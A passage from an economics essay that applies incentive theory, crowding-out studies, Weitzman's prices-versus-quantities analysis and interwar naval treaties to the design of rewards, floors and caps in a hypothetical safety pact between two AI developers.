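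Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Holmström and Milgrom report that firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The two kinds of store were otherwise very similar.

Alder resembles the driver who owns the van, because it owns its models and its name and would lose customers in a scandal. The theory therefore allows a stronger reward between companies than an employer would offer staff with the same duties. But if one of Alder's models contributed to a disaster, most of the harm would fall on the public, and other developers might face new restrictions. Ownership gives Alder little reason to search for failures that would mainly hurt others, so that part of the search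 depends on how much its leaders and staff care about preventing them.

Competition may leave little room for such concern. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2013) models employers who compete for talented workers. As competition grows, employers rely more on performance pay, and workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to write into a contract, including risk management. Under perfect competition, the resulting loss can exceed the loss a single dominant employer would cause by making incentives too weak. AI developers compete for researchers as well as customers, so they may already reward visible results so strongly that little hidden safety work gets done.

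In that case there would be less unmeasured work to protect. Suppose competition raises the value of capability work in the invented example from 80 to 180. The developer then spends only 5 units on each kind of safety work. Doubling the value of measured work raises it to 9.5 units and cuts unmeasured work to 4.8. That loss is about a quarter of a unit, compared with nine-tenths before. Fierce competition therefore makes a strong reward easier to justify, as long as the reward draws effort from capability work. The searching that remains may be unusually valuable, though, because a company that cuts its search to a minimum will probably drop the least promising ideas first.

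Some unpaid concern for safety seems to have survived. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading developers signed the call for tools to slow the field, and Anthropic later delayed a training run without payment from its rivals. But both acts were public and may have improved the reputations of those involved, which hidden searching would not. Evaluators would have to count the searchers inside each company to learn how much unpaid work a reward could displace.

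### Do rewards weaken a developer's own motives?

A reward can divert Alder's effort from searching to reports even if Alder values searching as much as ever, because reports are more profitable. The reward could also reduce how much Alder's leaders and staff care about the work, an effect economists call *crowding out*.

Crowding out would make matters worse in the invented example. Suppose the reward adds 10 to the value of measured safety work but halves the value the developer itself places on both kinds of safety work. The three values become 15, 5 and 80. Total safety work stays at 20 units, even though the developer could draw on its whole budget, and unmeasured safety work falls by half. If the pact then ends the reward and the developer's own motives do not recover, the values are 5, 5 and 80, and total safety work drops to about 11 units.

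The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after closing time and a teacher had to stay behind. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late pickups at these centres rose from an average of 8 per centre per week before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. After the researchers removed the fine in week 17, the average was nearly 19. The four centres without a fine averaged 10, 9 and 8 over the same three periods.

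Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In the first, parents did not know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps feared that the centre would exclude their child. They inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen. In the second, parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell from the data which explanation was right. They also expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

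The first explanation carries over to a pact fairly well. Without a pact, Alder does not know how its rivals, recruits or government would react if they learned that it had neglected its search. If the pact rewards reports but sets no consequence for poor searching, Alder may conclude that nobody will object. Its leaders could then search less, even if they care about safety as much as before, because the reaction they had feared now seems unlikely.

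*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) used the same design as the original study but recorded lateness for each family. Lateness rose again after centres introduced the fine, and rose further when they removed it. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This supports the original result, although the same two researchers ran both studies in the same kind of day-care centre.

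In the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, by contrast, late pickups fell by about 40% after the town began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). The town had designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and had explained it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the cost of lateness. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort.

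Because the town changed all of this at once, Deschamps and Pénin could not measure the effect of each feature, and they had no similar centres without a fine for comparison. Lateness was also much rarer initially than in Haifa, with about five late pickups a month at each centre. But the possibility of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation, since parents in Asnières had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen. A pact could similarly state that members may expel a developer for serious neglect of work that the pact does not reward.

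### Rewards, reputation and hidden work

Rewards can also cause crowding out through reputation. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), people do good partly because they care, partly for any reward, and partly to look caring and not greedy. Others see what they do but not why. When a reward is on offer, a good deed is weaker evidence of concern, so it improves the person's reputation less.

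Their model makes this precise. Let y be the reward for each unit of good work, and let θ measure how much people differ in their desire for money compared with how much they differ in their concern for the cause. If the two are unrelated, the weight that observers give to good work as evidence of concern is:

1 / (1 + y²θ²)

With θ equal to 1, the weight is 1 when there is no reward, a half when the reward y is 1, and a fifth when y is 2. The reward still attracts people who want money, so total good work can rise or fall. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's numerical cases, where reputation matters a great deal, the average contribution is 48 without a reward, falls to about 40 when y is 7, and returns to 48 only when y is close to 13. When people in the same example care less than half as much about reputation, every increase in the reward raises contributions.

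Bénabou and Tirole find support in an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the payment to a charity. Men's answers changed much less. *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, by Ariely, Bracha and Meier, also finds experimentally that payment crowds out the wish to look good, so it is more likely to backfire when the good deed is public.

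In a safety pact, this mechanism is a greater risk to Alder's reports than to its search. Recruits and journalists can see the reports, so a payment could spoil the reputation Alder earns by reporting. They cannot see most of the search, so it earns Alder little reputation to begin with. A small payment might therefore lead to fewer reports than no payment, without drawing anyone away from the search. This would be a reason to avoid small rewards, but it does not support the claim that rewards for measured work reduce unmeasured work.

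A reward can also convey bad news. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), a worker offered a bonus may infer that the task is unpleasant or that the manager doubts the worker's ability. This happens only if the manager knows something the worker does not and is more inclined to offer a bonus when the news is bad. Otherwise, a reward strengthens the worker's own motivation. Birch usually knows less about Alder's models than Alder does, so it has little bad news to reveal. Its offer may even help Alder. If Birch has found a dangerous behaviour in its own models and offers to pay for tests of it, Alder could take the offer as a warning and look harder.

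### Evidence beyond day-care centres

Laboratory experiments come closer to the question of unrewarded work. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments with 500 Swiss students. One student, the principal, offered a wage and requested an effort level from 1 to 20. Another, the agent, then chose how much effort to give. Each additional unit cost the agent 7 and brought the principal 35, so a selfish agent would choose 1 whatever the wage. In some rounds, the principal could also set a fine or a bonus, which could make effort of up to 12 worthwhile for a selfish agent.

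When students changed partners every round, average effort without fines or bonuses was a little above 4. Many agents therefore gave more effort than selfishness would predict. Fines and bonuses raised the average to 6.3, but agents gave no more effort than the contract made worthwhile, even though they would give extra under a plain wage. After the incentives ended, average effort was 1.8, compared with 4.2 in groups that had never had them. The drop was about half as large, and no longer statistically significant, when students had spent ten rounds with plain wages before the incentives began.

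Most of the damage came from principals offering lower wages after the incentives ended. Agents responded to a given wage much as before. The result therefore reflects the relationship between the two parties more than a change in the agents' character. In a factory, where the wage would stay the same, care might recover more easily, as it did among the packers in Fujian the day after they lost their bonus.

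Reviews disagree about how common crowding out is. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies, mostly in psychology, and found that tangible rewards made people less likely to continue an activity in their free time. Rewards for good performance reduced this measure by 0.28 standard deviations, and rewards for completing a task reduced it by 0.36. Because these studies measured whether people wanted to do the task afterwards, not how well they did it while being paid, they do not contradict the finding that pay has little average effect on performance.

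In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce were more sceptical of crowding out. They reviewed over 100 earlier tests, many of which reported only some measures of performance, and ran a field experiment in which they paid people for an interesting activity and then unexpectedly stopped paying them. Output, productivity and the number of people who quit fitted ordinary economic theory better than crowding out. They found weaker evidence that disappointment about the missing pay reduced quality. A pact that ended its rewards without warning could cause the same disappointment.

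Another review, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, covered 40 years of research. People's own motivation better predicted the quality of their work, while incentives better predicted the quantity, much as searching well differs from publishing many reports. Their own motivation also mattered less when incentives depended directly on performance. But the fact that motivation predicts quality better does not show that adding an incentive reduces quality.

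Few studies look at companies. Graafland found that government regulation directly improved firms' environmental performance but indirectly harmed it by weakening business leaders' own motives. Regulation raised performance overall only where leaders had little motivation to crowd out. This agrees with the earlier finding that a developer with no unpaid searchers has none to lose. But regulation sets requirements and does not pay for performance, so if crowding out is a serious danger, fixed obligations in a pact could also cause it.

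None of these studies observed an AI developer. They make crowding out plausible but do not show that a payment for one duty weakens a company's motives for another. Diversion has firmer support, because it needs only a profitable measure and a limited supply of people. The case for weak rewards can rest on diversion alone. A drafter who worries about crowding out should mainly avoid payments so small that they spoil the reputation developers gain from good work without buying more of it, and avoid abruptly ending payments that developers have come to expect.

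### When every member is both principal and agent

An employer gains nothing directly when a worker gives up a hobby to work longer hours, but Birch gains when Alder gives up capability work, because the two compete for the same customers. This difference changes the cost of a mutual reward.

Suppose a unit of capability work is worth 1 to the developer that does it, and three-quarters of this value is business taken from the other developer. In the shared-budget case, the reward leads a developer to give up about 7.3 units of capability work. Alder would lose 7.3 by doing this alone. If both developers do it, each wins back 5.5 because its rival has also slowed down, so each loses only 1.8. A reward that Alder or Birch would reject on its own can therefore cause each only a small loss when both adopt it. The advantage of acting together shrinks if a third developer outside the pact takes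 the customers that both have given up.

Searching, by contrast, is worth more to the two companies together than to Alder alone. If Alder's searchers find a new kind of failure and Alder shares it, Birch can look for the same failure in its own models. If the searchers prevent an accident, Birch avoids the restrictions that governments might have imposed on every developer. Alder has no reason to count these benefits to Birch when it decides how many searchers to move into reporting, so it will give up too much searching, even if only the two companies' interests count.

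A decline in goodwill could also spread because each developer has both roles. The students in Gächter and colleagues' experiments kept one role throughout, and the principals became less generous after the incentives ended. In a pact, each developer decides both how generous to be and how hard to work. If Birch shares fewer of its discoveries after the payments stop, Alder may search less on Birch's behalf, and Birch may then share even less. In the experiments, the fall after incentives ended was largest among students who kept the same partner, although these pairs still cooperated far more than strangers did.

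## Fixed obligations compared with weak rewards

Alder and Birch could drop the payments and promise each other a set amount of safety work. A developer that had kept its promise would gain nothing by taking another person off the search, so a fixed obligation may avoid diversion, depending on which activity it fixes and which developers it binds.

Economists compare such rules by their *marginal incentive*, which is what a developer gains or loses by doing one more unit of an activity. A weak reward of $50,000 per report gives Alder the same small gain for each one. A floor of 30 reports gives it a strong incentive to complete the thirtieth and none to complete the thirty-first. A cap has no effect until the developer reaches the limit, and then gives it a strong reason to stop. A prohibition is a cap of zero, so the penalty starts with the first unit.

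### A floor can divert as much effort as a reward

In the two-task example, a reward of 0.5 raised Alder's reporting from 0.67 units to 1.33 and cut its searching from 0.67 to 0.33. Suppose the pact instead requires 1.33 units of reporting without paying for it. Alder's condition for searching, u + ½m − 1 = 0, depends on the amount of reporting, m, and not the reason for it, so when m is 1.33, searching, u, is again 0.33.

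The results match because the last unit of required reporting costs Alder 0.5 more than it is worth to Alder, which is the amount the reward paid. Holmström and Milgrom note in a footnote that a principal who can measure a duty without error can use a linear payment to bring it to any level at no extra cost. So without noise or uncertainty, a reward can achieve any result that a floor can.

The main difference is that the floor leaves Alder about 0.17 worse off with no payment to make up for it, so Alder would accept it only in exchange for something. Birch could accept the same floor in return. When reporting and searching are both worth 1 to the other party, each developer then gains 0.33 from the other's floor and loses 0.17 from its own, so both are better off without any payment. When searching is worth 2, the gain from the other's reports and the loss from its reduced searching cancel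 out, leaving each developer 0.17 worse off.

A floor also diverts effort when safety work and capability work share one budget. If the developer in the example, with 100 units of resources, faces a floor of 18.2 on measured work, it divides the remaining 81.8 units between unmeasured safety work and capability work in the same one-to-eight ratio as before. Unmeasured safety work falls to 9.1, the same amount as when the reward doubled the value of measured work.

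### Capping the work that competes with safety

A cap on capability work has a different effect because it does not favour measured safety work over unmeasured safety work. If the pact caps capability work at 60 units, the developer has 40 left for safety. It values the two kinds of safety work equally, so it spends 20 on each.

| Rule | Measured safety | Unmeasured safety | Capability and other work |
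|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Reward that doubles the value of measured work | 18.2 | 9.1 | 72.7 |
| Floor of 18.2 on measured work | 18.2 | 9.1 | 72.7 |
| Cap of 60 on capability work | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Cap of 30 on training, none on serving customers | 14 | 14 | 72 |

The last row shows the main weakness of a cap, which is that the developer can spend the freed money on work the cap doesn't cover. Suppose 50 of the 80 units go to training new models and 30 to serving customers, and the pact limits only training, to 30 units. This frees 20 units, as many as the cap of 60 did, but the developer divides them among everything it still values, so 12 go to serving customers and only 4 to each kind of safety work. Unmeasured safety work still rises, but by less than half as much as under the cap of 60. The developer could also leave some of the money unspent.

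A cap can also divert effort within capability work, because developers may shift to whatever the cap does not count, as governments did under some historical arms limits.

As with a mutual reward, each developer loses much less from a cap if its rival adopts it too. On the earlier assumption about business taken from a rival, Alder would lose 20 by cutting 20 units of capability work alone, but only 5 if Birch made the same cut. A cap also makes a reward for measured work less dangerous. If the pact limits capability work to 60 and doubles the value of measured safety work, the developer spends 26.7 units on measured work and 13.3 on unmeasured work, up from the original 10.

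In their model of private business during working hours, Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than monitor how much of it an employee does. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a limit of 2% of working time. The employer therefore has to decide which private activities to allow.

The same reasoning applies to a project at Alder. Suppose the project is worth 1.6t − 0.1t² to Alder when t units of staff work on it, and each unit of staff on safety work is worth 1 to the members of the pact. With no reward for safety work, Alder adds staff to the project until another unit would add nothing, which happens at 8 units. The project is then worth 6.4, but the same staff would produce safety work worth 8, so the members should ban it. If the pact pays 0.5 per unit of safety work, Alder keeps only 5.5 units of staff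 on the project. The project is then worth about 5.8, more than the 5.5 those staff would contribute to safety, so the members should allow it.

This is why Holmström and Milgrom expect stronger rewards to come with more freedom, and limits to replace rewards when a duty is hard to measure. They also show that an employer may do best to ban the more valuable of two private activities if it takes up too much of the employee's time. Members of a pact could therefore agree to limit capability work even if they think it very valuable.

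In their model, all the time that a ban frees goes to the employer's task. This is a strong assumption for a developer, as the example of serving customers showed. The model also treats the employer's task as a single duty. If a developer has two safety duties, its own preferences determine how it divides the freed resources, so a cap does little for unmeasured work when the developer cares only about measured results.

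### Careful and careless developers

A floor binds only the developers below it. Earlier examples suggested that a strong reward does the most harm at developers that already do useful unpaid searching, and a well-placed floor can avoid affecting those developers.

Suppose a careful developer spends 20 units on each kind of safety work and 60 on capability work, while a careless one spends 5 on each and 90 on capability work. The table compares a floor of 20 units with a reward that doubles the value of measured work.

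| Rule | Careful developer: measured | Careful developer: unmeasured | Careless developer: measured | Careless developer: unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward | 33.3 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Floor of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4.2 |

Across the two developers, the reward adds 17.9 units of measured work and removes 3.6 units of unmeasured work. The floor adds 15 and removes only 0.8, because all the additional work comes from the careless developer, which does little searching that it could cut. That developer may refuse to join, however, because it bears the whole burden.

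The drawback of this protection is that developers have no reason to exceed the floor, so they may gather just above it, which economists call *bunching*. A careful developer could also reduce its work to the floor. If it did 20 units of measured work partly for fear of criticism, and the pact sets the floor at 15, it may decide that 15 is enough. Setting the floor at the level of the most careful member would avoid this but would be hard to negotiate.

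Floors also encourage gaming near the threshold. A developer with 28 acceptable reports in December has a strong reason to split two of them to reach 30. Under a weak reward, splitting two reports would earn it very little.

### Noise in the measure

Random variation in a payment does little harm to a large developer, but when there is a floor, bad luck can lead to a penalty. Suppose evaluators reject some of Alder's reports, so that the number they accept varies around Alder's target with a standard deviation of 3. To have a 95% chance of reaching a floor of 30, Alder must aim for about 35. In the original story, that would take five more people away from the search, and a harsher penalty would take even more.

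The pact could reduce the safety margin by averaging over several years. If luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, a four-year average has half the standard deviation of a single year's figure, and the margin falls from five reports a year to about 2.5.

Floors have an advantage when outsiders can check whether a developer has reached a level but cannot measure exactly how much it has done. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the economist Martin Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where inspectors could hardly record how much pollution seeps into the ground but could fairly easily enforce the use of a particular anti-pollution technology. Likewise, evaluators can easily confirm that Alder ran a required test but may disagree about how many points its testing deserves.

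### When nobody knows the costs in advance

The drafters of a pact will not know exactly what safety work costs. Weitzman's article, published in 1974, compares two ways for a planner to deal with this problem. The planner can order a quantity, which producers supply whatever it costs them. Or it can name a price, and producers, who find out their costs later, supply more when costs are low and less when they are high. Neither is perfect, because the planner must choose before anyone knows the costs. The expected advantage of the price over the quantity is approximately:

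Δ = σ²·B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, and C″ is how quickly the marginal cost rises with output. B″ is how quickly the marginal benefit changes with output, and is negative when each additional unit is worth less than the last.

The first term is the loss from fluctuating output. If marginal cost exceeds its expected value, producers facing a price cut their output by the excess divided by C″. These swings do more harm when the benefit curves more sharply. The second term is the saving from producing more when costs are low. The price is better than the quantity when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and worse in the opposite case. The formula assumes that uncertainty about costs is small enough for simple curves to describe costs and benefits near the planned output.

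Suppose the marginal cost of a report rises by $20,000 with each report, and the drafters' estimate of this cost is typically wrong by $200,000. With a payment per report, the number of reports would typically miss the target by 10. If the value of a report falls by $10,000 with each report, the payment is better than a fixed number by $0.5 million on average. If the value falls by $60,000 with each report, the fixed number is better by $2 million on average.

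A fixed obligation therefore suits duties where a certain amount is enough and anything less is dangerous. The first competent test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is very valuable, but a tenth test of the same thing is worth much less. A payment suits work where each additional unit adds about the same value, such as fixing minor security flaws. Weitzman gives the extreme example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where a planner should order the flights instead of setting a price and hoping it attracts the right number.

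The formula can also account for diversion. Suppose that in the two-task example the marginal cost of reporting is 0.25 higher or lower than expected. With a reward of 0.5, Alder does 1 unit of reporting and 0.5 of searching in a costly year, and 1.67 of reporting and 0.17 of searching in a cheap one. With a reporting floor of 1.33, searching stays at 0.33. The reward is better by about 0.04, because both duties have a constant value per unit in this example. But the last few searchers may be worth more than the others. The floor would be better if the value of another unit of searching rose from 1 when searching was 0.33 to more than 1.5 when it fell to 0.17.

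Uncertainty about benefits affects the comparison only if benefits are correlated with costs. This could easily happen in AI safety, because a model that behaves in unfamiliar ways may be both harder to test and more important to test. A payment would then produce the fewest reports when they were most valuable. In the case where the payment was better by $0.5 million, if the value of a report is also uncertain by $200,000 and has a correlation of 0.5 with its cost, the fixed number becomes better by $0.5 million.

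Having several producers can strengthen the case for payments, because developers with low costs then do more of the work, while equal quotas ignore differences in cost. If six developers supplied the reports and their costs were unrelated, the case that favoured the fixed number by $2 million would favour a payment by $0.5 million, but a correlation above 0.2 between their costs would make the fixed number better again. Weitzman expected producers with similar technology to have closely correlated costs. Leading AI developers use similar chips and hire from the same pool of experts, so their number probably adds little to the case for payments.

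Weitzman's planner sets rules for the producers, whereas members of a pact choose rules for themselves and may act strategically. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, studied governments that each regulate pollution affecting the others. When their uncertainties are independent, each government should still choose between a price and a quantity by comparing the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost. This suggests the rule does not require a central planner, although rival companies differ from governments in many ways.

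### Raising a floor in steps

Weitzman argues that setting the right price takes the same knowledge as setting the right quantity, although some economists favour prices because they supposedly require less information. Members of a pact can gather some of this knowledge by starting with a low floor and raising it. If evaluators count the searchers before each increase, the members can stop when the count starts to fall. They could also raise a weak reward step by step, but every increase would affect careful developers as well as careless ones.

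Developers have a reason to exaggerate their costs before the members set a floor or a payment. Exaggerating becomes harder once the work begins, if someone can monitor output and spending. If the members base next year's floor on this year's results, a developer that exceeds the floor raises its own future floor, so it has another reason to do only what is required. The members could avoid this by agreeing on the schedule of increases in advance, but they would then learn less from the results.

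*Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, by Pizer and Prest, finds that repeated updates can favour regulating quantities over regulating prices. In its basic model, firms can trade regulated quantities over time, so their current decisions reflect the rules they expect later. A government can use this to reach the best outcome in every period, which it cannot do with a price that stays fixed between updates. The pact would have this feature only if developers could carry extra reports forward to a later year. That makes sense for general research tools, but it would be dangerous for tests of a new model, because last year's reports do not show whether this year's model is safe.

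### Leaving a verifiable duty out of the pact

Alder and Birch could leave some verifiable work out of the pact instead of setting a floor or a reward for it. Rasmusen explains two arguments economists make for doing so. The parties may fear that the contract will concentrate incentives on whatever it covers, which is the diversion problem. Or one party may want to keep something in reserve as a threat against misconduct that it cannot prove.

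The second argument, from Bernheim and Whinston's *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998), is that once some aspects of performance are unverifiable, it is often best to leave other, verifiable aspects unspecified. Sanga (2017) describes the intuition that if one party's performance is partly unverifiable, the contract might leave the other party discretion over its own verifiable performance.

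For example, the pact could fix the amount of computing power Birch lends Alder for safety research each year. Anyone could verify the amount, but Birch would have to lend it even after learning that Alder had neglected its search. If the pact leaves the amount open, Birch can respond to neglect by lending less the next year, which gives Alder a reason to keep searching even though nobody can prove what Alder does.

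The threat works only if Birch can see roughly how well Alder searches and both expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose neglecting the search would save Alder 2 this year, Birch's help is worth 1 a year, and Birch would respond to neglect by ending its help permanently from next year. If the pact has an 80% chance of surviving each year, Alder can expect four more years of help, which are worth more than the saving. If the chance is 50%, Alder can expect only one more year of help, so it neglects the search.

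Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, tested similar conditions in a laboratory. Buyers offered contracts to sellers, who chose the quality of a good. When a computer could enforce every level of quality, 81% of trades used complete contracts, and nearly half reached the best possible quality. When the computer could enforce only some levels and there was an 80% chance that the relationship would continue for another round, about 65% of trades used contracts that left out even the terms the computer could have enforced for free. When that chance was 50%, most trades used complete contracts, and incomplete ones did no better and left both sides less sure what the other would do.

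Erkal and colleagues also found that promises outside the contract needed to be believable. Buyers often failed to pay very large bonuses, and sellers tended to reject offers that promised them. When promised bonuses were too small, sellers cut quality. In their theory, parties gain from leaving terms out of the contract only when the levels they could enforce are far from the best level. A pact whose evaluators could verify nearly everything that matters would do better to put those terms in writing.

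Evidence from outside the laboratory is indirect. Sanga (2018), in *Incomplete Contracts*, examined contracts between large American companies and their executives. In California, where noncompete agreements are void, companies pay departing executives in instalments they can withhold, which encourages the executives to stay away from competitors. Where such agreements are valid, the same companies pay upfront and have no discretion. This fits Bernheim and Whinston's argument, although an employer can stop paying a former executive at little risk to itself.

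Birch may not have such a convenient threat. Cutting the computing power that Alder uses for safety research could make Alder's models more dangerous to everyone, including Birch. Members should therefore keep discretion over benefits that are mainly commercial and write down the duties whose loss would endanger the public.

Formal enforcement may also weaken informal enforcement. In *Relational Contracts and the New Formalism*, Whitford discusses an argument by the law professors Robert Scott and Paul Stephan that coercive enforcement of international agreements can lead the parties to rely less on their own remedies. Whitford finds this plausible but admits knowing little about such agreements. The argument would count against heavy fines for missing a floor if developers already keep their promises for fear of losing one another's cooperation.

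### A floor on the wrong company

A floor can also reduce safety by changing who does the work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety, and a downstream company, such as a maker of medical software, adapts it and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

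In a simple case, the companies split the revenue equally and total revenue equals the final level of safety. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Each earns 0.25 in revenue at a cost of 0.0625, for a profit of about 0.19.

Suppose a regulator requires the downstream company to deliver at least 0.49. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the downstream company must do all the work. It receives half of 0.49, or about 0.25, without doing any work, which leaves it better off than before. The downstream company barely breaks even, and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A weaker floor can lower the final level further. At 0.38, the developer still prefers to add nothing, and the final level is 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer goes back to adding 0.25, and the floor has no effect.

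The paper proves that for any fixed split in which both companies get some revenue, some floor on the downstream company lowers safety in this way. It also gives an example in which the companies bargain over the split after learning of the floor, and a floor of 0.49 again lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

A second floor can prevent this. If the regulator also requires the developer to add the 0.25 it was already adding, the final level returns to 0.50. Higher floors on both companies can benefit everyone. When the developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream company must raise the level to 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without a binding rule, neither could trust the other to do the extra work.

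Both companies then do exactly what the rules require, which is another case of bunching. But in a version of the model with both safety and performance, companies sometimes exceed the safety floor when investing in one makes the other cheaper. As with reporting and searching, the side effects of the rule depend on whether the two activities help or hinder each other.

In these examples, safety falls because one company relies on another, whereas diversion shifts effort between duties within a company. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety directly and that safer products earn more. This risk is most relevant to a pact that places duties on outside testers or on companies that adapt a developer's AI model, because the developer might then cut its own testing.

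### State laws as floors on documents

American state laws on advanced AI mostly set minimum requirements for documents. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers, a payments news outlet. It will require developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but gives developers 15 days to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

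A duty to publish a framework probably diverts few people from the search, because policy staff and lawyers can write much of the text. But a developer gains nothing under such a rule by making its framework more demanding than the law requires, and vague text is still the safer choice. Illinois's audits could help if auditors check whether a developer followed its framework, although they would still have little to check in a vague one.

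A duty to report incidents is riskier because, like a reward for low incident counts, it slightly discourages searching, since each discovery brings paperwork and possibly bad publicity. If it lowers the value of searching to Alder by 0.1 per unit in the two-task example, with no other reward or floor, searching falls by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.53. Lawmakers could offset this by penalising concealment heavily and treating promptly reported discoveries leniently.

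A floor also has little effect if missing it costs less than meeting it. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers. A developer might treat that as a price, as some parents in Haifa seem to have treated the late fee, unless it also fears publicity or larger fines for later violations. Floors do the most good at careless developers, but New York selects developers by size, so it would require a careful developer with $600 million in revenue to publish and exempt a careless one with $400 million.

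## What happened when rivals limited only what could be counted

A developer whose pact caps training can spend the freed money on serving customers. Governments had the same problem with earlier agreements to limit battleships, nuclear missile launchers and the carbon dioxide that cars emit in laboratory tests. Each agreement limited one quantity that outsiders could measure and left a closely related one unrestricted.

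### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were heading towards an expensive race to build *capital ships*, the battleships and battlecruisers with the heaviest guns. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by listing the ships each navy should give up (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*). The United States would scrap or cancel 30 ships totalling 846,000 tons and keep 18. Britain would keep 22 and Japan ten. Hughes also proposed that nobody build capital ships for ten years. The treaty the powers signed in February 1922 followed this plan closely. It set the capital-ship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3 and limited new ships to 35,000 tons each.

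The treaty did not limit how many warships of 10,000 tons or less a navy could build, including cruisers, the fast, medium-sized ships that protected trade routes. Cruisers were as easy to count as battleships, so difficulty of measurement does not explain why the negotiators left them out. According to Hall, Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, argued that Britain's need for cruisers depended on its empire and trade, regardless of what other navies had. France took a similar view. Most navies also had a surplus of small ships from the war, and the public and finance ministries cared more about battleships, so the negotiators did not risk the main agreement over smaller ships.

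Naval architects then tried to design the most powerful ship that would escape the rules for capital ships. The new heavy cruiser had eight-inch guns and displaced nearly 10,000 tons, and Hall attributes this design almost entirely to the treaty. Japan declared two of its cruiser classes at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly displaced some 3,000 tons more. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser limits in 1927, and by 1929 Britain and the United States were on the brink of a cruiser-building race.

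The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and capped the total tonnage of light cruisers. Hall finds that for the next four years Britain and the United States kept their smaller classes of ship at almost exactly their earlier levels, well below what the treaty allowed. But France and Italy stayed outside the new limits and continued their rivalry in the Mediterranean, while Japan built up to its limits and bent them where it could. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Japanese delegates walked out of the next round of talks in January 1936, and the treaties expired at the end of that year.

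Navies would probably have built some of these cruisers anyway. The United States had built none during the war and lacked modern ones, and Britain wanted a large number regardless of the treaty. The treaty's influence is clearer in the new ships' size and guns than in their number. The shift to cruisers was also much smaller than the cut in capital ships. At 10,000 tons each, the 18 heavy cruisers that the London treaty allowed the United States would total 180,000 tons, about a fifth of the capital-ship tonnage that Hughes had offered to give up, although half of those 30 capital ships were old.

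Writers on the period disagree about how much the battleship limits achieved. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that without them the three navies would have been in an enormously expensive building race by the mid-1920s. Hall gives some reason to doubt this, since Western governments were already cutting spending, and admirals accepted the limits partly because they didn't want their own fleets to be the only ones shrinking. Hall concludes that the treaties failed to halt naval rivalry, though they let Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States with little friction. *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), a Libertarian Institute review of John Jordan's history of the five fleets, finds support in the book for a more favorable verdict, crediting the Washington treaty with achieving its limited aims.

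The eight-year delay in limiting cruisers weakened the later agreement. In 1922 Japan had accepted 60% of the British and American tonnage in capital ships. By 1930 it had more than 60% of their numbers in several smaller classes, so the same ratio would have forced Japan to cut its fleet while the other two cut nothing. Japan therefore obtained about 70% in these classes and equality in submarines. Members that build in an unrestricted category gain bargaining power when others later try to limit it. Drafters who must leave a category unrestricted could agree at the start on the ratio that will apply once they limit it.

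### Missile launchers and warheads

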